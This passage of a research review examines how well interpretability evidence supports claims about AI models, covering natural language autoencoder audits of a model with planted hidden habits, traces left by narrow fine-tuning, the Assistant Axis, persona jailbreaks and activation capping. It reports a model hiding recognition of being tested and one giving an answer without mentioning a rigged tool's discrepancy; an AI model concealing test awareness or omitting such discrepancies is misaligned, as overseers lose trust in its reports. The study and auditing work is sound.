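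The descriptions still contain many false statements. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 read about Korean historical records, a description named a source the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more often true than specific details, and true statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, although the share recovered rose.

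Researchers can check these errors against the text that the model was reading, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

### Auditing with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the method to an AI auditor investigating the model with the invented Oxford study. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits matched documented biases in reward models. Noticing only a habit, such as repeatedly recommending chocolate, did not count as success.

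Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with the autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. When the auditor could search the documents used in the model's first stage of training, it did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

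Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training text never mentioned it. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the documents about the study. The researchers believe that training the autoencoder brought out this knowledge. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a description came from the activation and how much from what the verbaliser already knew. The result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

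### Do independent methods agree?

A model in real use has no planted behaviour to check an explanation against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked several findings about Claude Opus 4.6 in other ways.

An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated only the user's message into English, and they later found such data.

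In another test, the model had to calculate a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's result did.

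They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering vectors. In one case, the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed the rhyme words to match. Steering with this edit changed the ending as intended about half the time. But replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the model's behaviour.

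Some of these checks are more independent than others. The rhyme test uses the autoencoder's own reconstructor, and the attribution graph is based on the same model's activations. The training data gives the best support because it is a separate source and the researchers predicted what they would find there. But these are selected cases, so they don't show how often a hypothesis based on the descriptions is right.

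The researchers could not directly check whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested without saying so, so they changed things that should affect this recognition. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in safety evaluations than in real use, and more often when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic reduced the mentions or left them unchanged. A researcher could test a claim about expertise in the same way, by adding and removing clues about what the user knows. In one evaluation, though, the method revealed recognition less often than the model's written reasoning did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

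Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain whole networks to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months.

### Why planted habits may be too easy to find

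Developers make a chatbot helpful by training it on a wide range of conversations, whereas most planted behaviours come from a narrow dataset, which leaves a strong trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. They ran both versions of each model on unrelated web pages and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. Steering with this average made the models write text resembling the fine-tuning data. When steered this way and asked for a joke, a model trained on false facts about baking would start writing about cakes.

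An AI auditor given this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. The best auditor without it managed 39% after up to 50 exchanges. The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. In two of the three models they examined, removing the trace made the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning data but better at predicting ordinary text.

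The method revealed little or no trace in models with broad, chat-style fine-tuning. This kind of training makes a chatbot helpful, so the 91% success rate is a poor guide to how well the method would explain helpfulness.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible when planting a habit. In their tests, this greatly reduced the trace, although some models also learned the planted facts less well. Later evidence is less consistent. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in two small models. The habits included a preference for Italian food and a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given habit about equally often. They then looked for the habit with activation oracles, which are language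 models trained to answer questions about activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

Two other ways of planting the habits usually made them harder to find. In the first, the researchers altered part of the data from the model's original training on human preferences, so the model learned the habit along with everything else, which is closer to how a chatbot becomes helpful. In the second, they trained a new model from a different family on the replies of a model that already had the habit. The oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the models trained on their replies.

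If the team's test for expertise lost accuracy in the same proportion, it would detect a real expertise mechanism 32% of the time instead of 80%. With the same false-alarm rate, a result of "expertise" would be right 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.2) = 62% of the time. The team would not notice the drop in accuracy if it had planted the mechanism in only one way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in many ways, with habits of equal strength.

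*How to train your model organism* (2026) tries to measure realism directly, using medical models. It recommends training on preferences between replies instead of example replies, then moving the weights partway back towards the original model's. It also advises against mixing in chat data. This is in tension with the advice from Minder and colleagues, although they mixed in web text rather than conversations. Its measures of realism correlate with how easily auditors find the habit, but it warns that researchers who optimise for these measures could produce models that score well without being realistic.

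## How well has the Assistant Axis been verified as an account of helpful behaviour?

A chatbot normally replies as a helpful assistant, but it will play another character, such as a pirate, if a user asks. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference between the assistant and other characters in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They propose that one direction in the activations, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its default character. Nobody deliberately built this direction into the models, so there is no known answer to check the proposal against, but other teams have since repeated or extended parts of the work.

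### Building the axis

The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and five system prompts for each (a system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation). They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, for example about people who take credit for others' work. They then built the axis as follows:

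1. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
2. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it.
3. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the replies, keeping full and partial role-play separate.
4. They collected 1,200 replies to the same questions with no system prompt or one that told the model to answer as itself, and averaged those activations too.
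5. They subtracted one average from the other:

axis = average as the default assistant − average over the fully played roles

The Assistant Axis is computed with the difference-of-means method from the hedging example. An axis computed this way will have the default assistant at one end regardless, so its position there isn't evidence of what the model has learned.

In a second, more informative analysis, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, on the role vectors alone. They then added the default assistant, which was about 3% of the way in from one end of this leading component, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine components. The leading component also resembled the axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. However, the analysis included the vectors for partial role-play, so the component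 may partly reflect whether a reply mentions being an AI.

The pattern did not hold in a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the default assistant was not at either end of the leading component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend building the axis by subtraction, which always produces an axis, even in models where the main difference between characters has little to do with the assistant.

### What the claim is

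Lu and colleagues claim that the axis captures the extent to which a model is operating in its default assistant mode, and that moving activations along it changes how readily the model adopts other personas. They also claim that models far from the assistant end are more likely to give harmful replies, and that keeping activations near that end prevents much of the harm. Anthropic, where three of the researchers work, says the axis plays a causal role in the models' personas.

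The paper's abstract says that steering towards the assistant end reinforces "helpful and harmless behavior", but none of the findings explain what makes one reply more helpful than another. The researchers also acknowledge that the axis captures only one notion of the assistant, and that it probably isn't fully linear. They don't trace which parts of the network compute a model's position on the axis or how later layers use it. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, the axis is only part of an explanation.

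### Agreement between the three models

The order of the roles along the leading component was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. But Gemma's correlations with the other two models were below 0.61 on the second component and close to zero on the third.

The agreement could still come from the text of the replies. Any model will fill its replies with imagery when playing a ghost and with recommendations when playing a consultant. Activations averaged over those replies will reflect the difference even if the model has no representation of its own character.

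Lu and colleagues ran the chat version of Gemma's replies through the base version, which had not been trained as a chatbot. The two versions' vectors for each role had cosine similarities above 0.99, and their leading components had a cosine similarity of 0.93. The researchers conclude that models probably inherit these differences between personas from their original training text. But both versions processed the same words, so we would also expect this result if the component represented the style of the text. Repeating the analysis with the token embeddings alone, as Méloux and colleagues did for place names, would show how much of the component is present in the words themselves.

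### What steering changed

To test whether the models use the direction, Lu and colleagues gave them 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Are you a large language model?" Without steering, the models usually answered that they were AIs. When the models were steered away from the assistant end, Qwen's answers included made-up human backstories, Gemma's more often presented nonhuman characters, and Llama's did both about equally. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

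The test used new prompts, but it measured the same distinction that the axis came from, because the judge had counted a reply as full role-play only if the model didn't present itself as an AI.

The second test is more independent because it measures harm. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell a model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the jailbreaks, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the same questions asked without one. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful replies significantly, usually because the model redirected the conversation to something harmless instead of refusing. The judge model agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 replies.

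The controls are the weakest part of these experiments. The paper, including its appendices, compares the axis with only one other direction, the leading component. Steering with that component had similar effects, but it is too similar to the axis to be a control. As Luo and colleagues found for sycophancy, a direction that only partly resembles the real one can have most of its effect. Without controls using random directions, shuffled labels and rival concepts, we can't tell how much of the reduction in harm depends on the assistant in particular.

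A result from *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, illustrates the risk. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and demonstrated a required output format raised compliance with four other formats by 8.1 percentage points. An exchange with the same structure but no mention of a persona did just as well.

### Does position on the axis predict behaviour?

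Lu and colleagues also studied how models move along the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the user. The three models mostly stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The researchers then tried to predict a model's position on the axis from the user's latest message, using a regression. They turned about 15,000 messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise meaning. The regression explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

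The paper mentions no held-out messages for this regression. The embeddings have 1,024 entries, so an ordinary regression on pure noise would have an R² of about 1,024/15,000, or 0.07. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain the higher figures, but it could explain much of the 0.10 for movement.

These figures also complicate the idea of drift, in which a model gradually loses its character. If the latest message largely determines the model's position on the axis, the model may only be responding to users whose messages become more emotional or philosophical. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen began far from the assistant end while playing a criminal, and returned after the user asked ordinary how-to questions. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by ending many different conversations with the same message. If earlier turns have a lasting effect, the model's position should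 still differ across those conversations.

The regression predicts activations from text, but users care about the replies. To study those, Lu and colleagues paired each role with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Models that were further from the assistant after the opening turn tended to give a larger share of harmful replies. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. A forecaster who knew only the names of the roles might do better, since it is easy to guess that a model playing a demon will give more harmful replies than one playing an angel. The paper doesn't include a forecast of this kind, so it doesn't show what the axis adds to the role names.

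### The angel and the demon

According to Lu and colleagues, the angel and demon personas are a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. This follows from how they built the axis.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for how far the model speaks as itself and one for malice (the numbers are invented). The default assistant is at (3, 0), the angel at (−2, −2) and the demon at (−2, 2). If the other roles are balanced in the same way, the average role is at (−2, 0). Subtracting it from the default gives (5, 0), so the axis runs along the first coordinate. The angel and the demon are both at −2 on this axis, because malice cancels out when kind and cruel roles are averaged.

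So a low position shows that a model is playing a character other than the assistant, but not which character. Lu and colleagues interpret their results similarly, saying that leaving the assistant persona makes it possible for a model to take on harmful traits. A developer could use the axis as an early warning, but it would also flag many harmless characters, such as angels.

### Limiting movement along the axis

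The paper's most striking result comes from activation capping, which changes an activation only if its position on the axis is below a minimum, τ. For an activation *h* and an axis *v* of length 1,

*h* → *h* − *v* × min(*v*·*h* − τ, 0)

With τ = 1, capping leaves the default assistant at (3, 0) and moves the demon from (−2, 2) to (1, 2) without changing its malice. If capping still makes the demon's replies less harmful, later layers must use the two coordinates together, so that malice affects the reply mainly when the model is in character. Lu and colleagues did not test this directly.

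The Assistant Axis paper tested capping several neighbouring layers at once in Qwen and Llama. The best settings cut harmful replies to jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with little or no loss on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's own summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

The researchers tried four values of τ and many ranges of layers, and picked the best using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they report the result. Picking the best this way tends to exaggerate the reduction in harmful replies (the winner's curse), but it can't account for most of it. Suppose capping lowered harmful replies from 80% to 32%. The 1,100 prompts cover 44 kinds of harm, with about 25 prompts for each. If results for the same kind have a correlation of 0.2, the prompts provide about as much information as 190 independent ones,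 and the typical sampling error is 3.4 percentage points. The best of a few dozen equally good settings would look better than it is by about twice that, or 7 points. The true figure would then be 39%, still a reduction of about half.

The claim about the benchmarks is that capping left scores unchanged. The instruction-following test has 541 problems, so a score of 80% has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, and the emotional intelligence test has only 171 problems. Some settings slightly improved the scores, as would happen by chance if the researchers tried enough settings. Running the models with a different software library lowered scores by 2% to 3%. Testing on fresh problems would show whether capping slightly reduces performance.

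Capping may also affect more conversations than its name suggests. Lu and colleagues note that their chosen τ is roughly the default assistant's average position. If so, a large share of ordinary replies would fall below it.

The paper also tests capping on a few long conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that it was becoming conscious, and in another, Llama supported a user who hinted at suicide. With capping, both models responded much more sensibly to the same messages. These examples are useful because they are outside the jailbreak set, but the researchers selected them, and there is no comparison with capping along a random direction.

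### Did anyone measure help?

No experiment in the paper measured whether users got better help. The four benchmarks measure abilities that a helpful model needs, and the researchers used them to check for damage to those abilities. The other outcomes were whether a model claimed to be an AI and whether it gave harmful information.

The closest thing to evidence about helpfulness comes from steering base models. When Lu and colleagues had them continue the phrase "My job is to", steering towards the assistant end of the axis made the models write more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. The models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. This suggests that the axis was already associated with helpful people before chat training, but a model that describes itself as helpful may still give poor advice.

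*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the same association without using activations. It fine-tuned chat models on stories in which helpful characters talk about bees when someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive characters talk about crows. Afterwards, the assistant was more likely to adopt the helpful characters' habit. Across many such experiments, it picked up more from characters who resembled it. Models therefore seem to connect the assistant with helpful people, though this doesn't show that the axis represents the connection.

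A model can also speak as the assistant without giving a helpful reply. A chatbot that praises a cover letter naming the wrong company and one that points out the mistake are both speaking as the assistant. To explain helpfulness, the axis would have to distinguish between these replies, and nobody built or tested it to do that.

### What the default and the roles have in common

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look at the assistant in more detail. They compared the features active in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, when it replied as the default assistant, as four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of short stories.

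The personas shared many of the assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of replies by the assistant and by every persona. Another, which makes the model present itself as artificial, was active in 47% to 98.9% of replies, depending on the persona. Characters in the stories had almost none of the features for the assistant's traits.

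This matters because subtraction removes whatever the two averages share. If the earlier example had a third coordinate for trying to meet the user's needs, and its value were 4 for both the default assistant and the average role, the difference would be (5, 0, 0). The axis would then leave out trying to meet the user's needs, which is essential to helpful replies. If the larger models resemble Gemma 3 4B in this respect, the axis omits every part of helpfulness that persists during role-play.

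Danilov and colleagues also found features that may explain what the axis measures. One was active in 4.3% of the assistant's replies, 45% of the teacher's, and nearly all replies by the other personas and the story characters. Increasing it made the writing more literary and the characters deeper, while reducing it brought back the assistant's usual manner, as though the model were describing a character instead of being one. This feature and a related one help to produce a state that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode.

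To connect this with the axis, they built a similar direction from their own personas and used it only as a measuring scale. Steering with 11 narrative features, including these two, moved activations further along that scale than steering with random features did. The feature was also active more often when users expressed stress (23% of replies) or anger (16.2%), which fits the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations. So the axis may largely represent immersion in a fictional voice, which would also explain why extreme steering produces mystical prose.

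The evidence comes mainly from one small model, Gemma, with four personas and very emotional prompts. The researchers confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B, but the details differed, as Gemma entered the immersive state at once and Llama entered it gradually over several turns.

### A part of helpfulness that the axis doesn't control

To give good answers, a chatbot has to judge which sources to trust. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested this by pairing trivia questions with a note saying that a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers.

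They then ablated three directions in turn: one representing endorsement by a source, one representing endorsement by the user, and an Assistant Axis that they built for each model.

| Model | Source direction ablated | User direction ablated | Assistant Axis ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −69.6 | −10.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS | −77.5 | −9.4 | +0.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| OLMo-2 | −65.9 | −2.3 | −70.1 |

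The figures show the percentage-point change in how often the model accepted the source's wrong answer. Ablating the axis made almost no difference in the first three models. OLMo-2 is an exception, at least at the layer tested, and Kumar and Chopra exclude it from their causal conclusion. In a separate comparison, ablating the axis had little effect in any of the five models they tried.

This is good evidence that deferring to a source doesn't depend on the axis in those three models. It is weaker evidence about the axis itself, because the researchers chose layers where ablation had a large effect on deference, including a very early one in Qwen3.5, while Lu and colleagues steered at the middle layer. To interpret the zeros, we'd need to know whether the same ablation changes the model's persona at those layers.

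The directions for deferring to a source were also nearly perpendicular to the axis. That alone proves little, because ablating the source directions had very different effects from ablating the user directions, even though the two had cosines of 0.90 to 0.99 with each other.

### Does the axis stay the same in other languages?

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B using 31 languages. The English axis was built from only 30 roles and 50 questions but had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, so the method is repeatable.

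For the other 30 languages, cosines with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise doesn't explain the low figure for Swahili. Two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If the two languages shared the same underlying axis, noise would reduce the cosine between them only to about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one, although Chinese was an exception. The team used machine translations that no native speaker had checked, so poor translations might contribute to this pattern.

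In all 30 languages, the model's default state was below the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set using English, so capping with that minimum would alter ordinary replies in all of them.

Yoo and colleagues also steered the model in nine languages, using a jailbreak that was not in the original study. Without steering, the model gave clear help with 51.1% of harmful requests. Steering towards the assistant end lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. This is the best independent support for the claim about harm, because neither the jailbreak nor the languages were used to find the original axis. However, the study included only one random control direction.

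The English axis worked almost as well as each language's own. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English one. Here too, successful steering doesn't show exactly which direction the model uses.

They also examined which words each axis makes the model more likely to produce. At the assistant end, these were mostly nouns related to assistance, such as "recommendations". At the other end, they were mainly Chinese literary terms, which again fits the idea that the axis separates practical replies from immersive fiction.

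### The evidence, test by test

There is fairly good evidence that the Assistant Axis affects how readily several open models leave their default voice, and that keeping them in that voice makes persona jailbreaks less effective. The axis is mostly untested as an account of helpful behaviour, and the tests that bear on helpfulness suggest that it doesn't capture important parts of that behaviour.

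| Kind of test | What researchers did | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Related position to users' messages and to later harmful replies | R² of 0.53 to 0.77 for position; correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with harm | Forecasts fixed in advance, and a rival forecaster who sees only the text |
| Intervention | Steered three models and capped two; Yoo and colleagues steered with another jailbreak | Fewer harmful replies | Swaps of position between conversations |
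| Controls | Compared the axis with the leading component; later studies added a random direction and random features | The leading component steered about as well | Many random, shuffled and rival directions that cause equal disruption |
| Statistics | Chose the best of many capping settings | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies | The chosen setting on fresh jailbreaks and benchmark problems |
| Other models and languages | Compared the order of roles in three models, and the axis in 31 languages | Correlations above 0.92; cosines of 0.378 to 0.911 with English | A baseline that uses only the words, and tests on the strongest current models |
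| Specific parts of helpfulness | Kumar and Chopra ablated the axis and measured deference to sources | Almost no change in three models, a large one in OLMo-2 | Proof that the same ablation changes persona |
| Planted behaviour | None in these studies | None | A model trained to help in one voice and not in another |
| Help to users | Ran four capability benchmarks | Scores held up | People using the replies to solve problems |

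### The experiment that would matter most

The most useful experiment would separate helping from sounding like an assistant. Researchers could ask a model to explain a set of maths problems in its ordinary voice and as a pirate. In each voice, half the replies would explain the method properly and half would offer only vague encouragement. If position on the axis reflects how much the model helps, the proper explanations should be nearer the assistant end in both voices. Both kinds of pirate reply should be far from that end if position instead reflects immersion in a character.

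The researchers would then change the position and measure the effect on people. They would use only the ordinary voice, since pirate talk might itself slow readers down. For each problem, they would generate one reply with the position raised and one with it lowered, keeping the position within the range that ordinary replies cover. They would do the same with a set of random directions that disrupt the model equally. Each participant would try to solve the problem using one reply, as in the trials by Balepur and colleagues.

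If 60% of people solve a problem with the lowered replies and 65% with the raised ones, the team would need about 1,500 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total of about 3,000 is fewer than Balepur and colleagues collected, though testing the random directions would require more. If the raised replies helped people more, the random directions didn't match that improvement, and readers couldn't tell the replies apart by voice, this would be the first direct evidence that the axis is related to helping people. If people did equally well with both kinds of reply, the axis would look much more like a measure of character.
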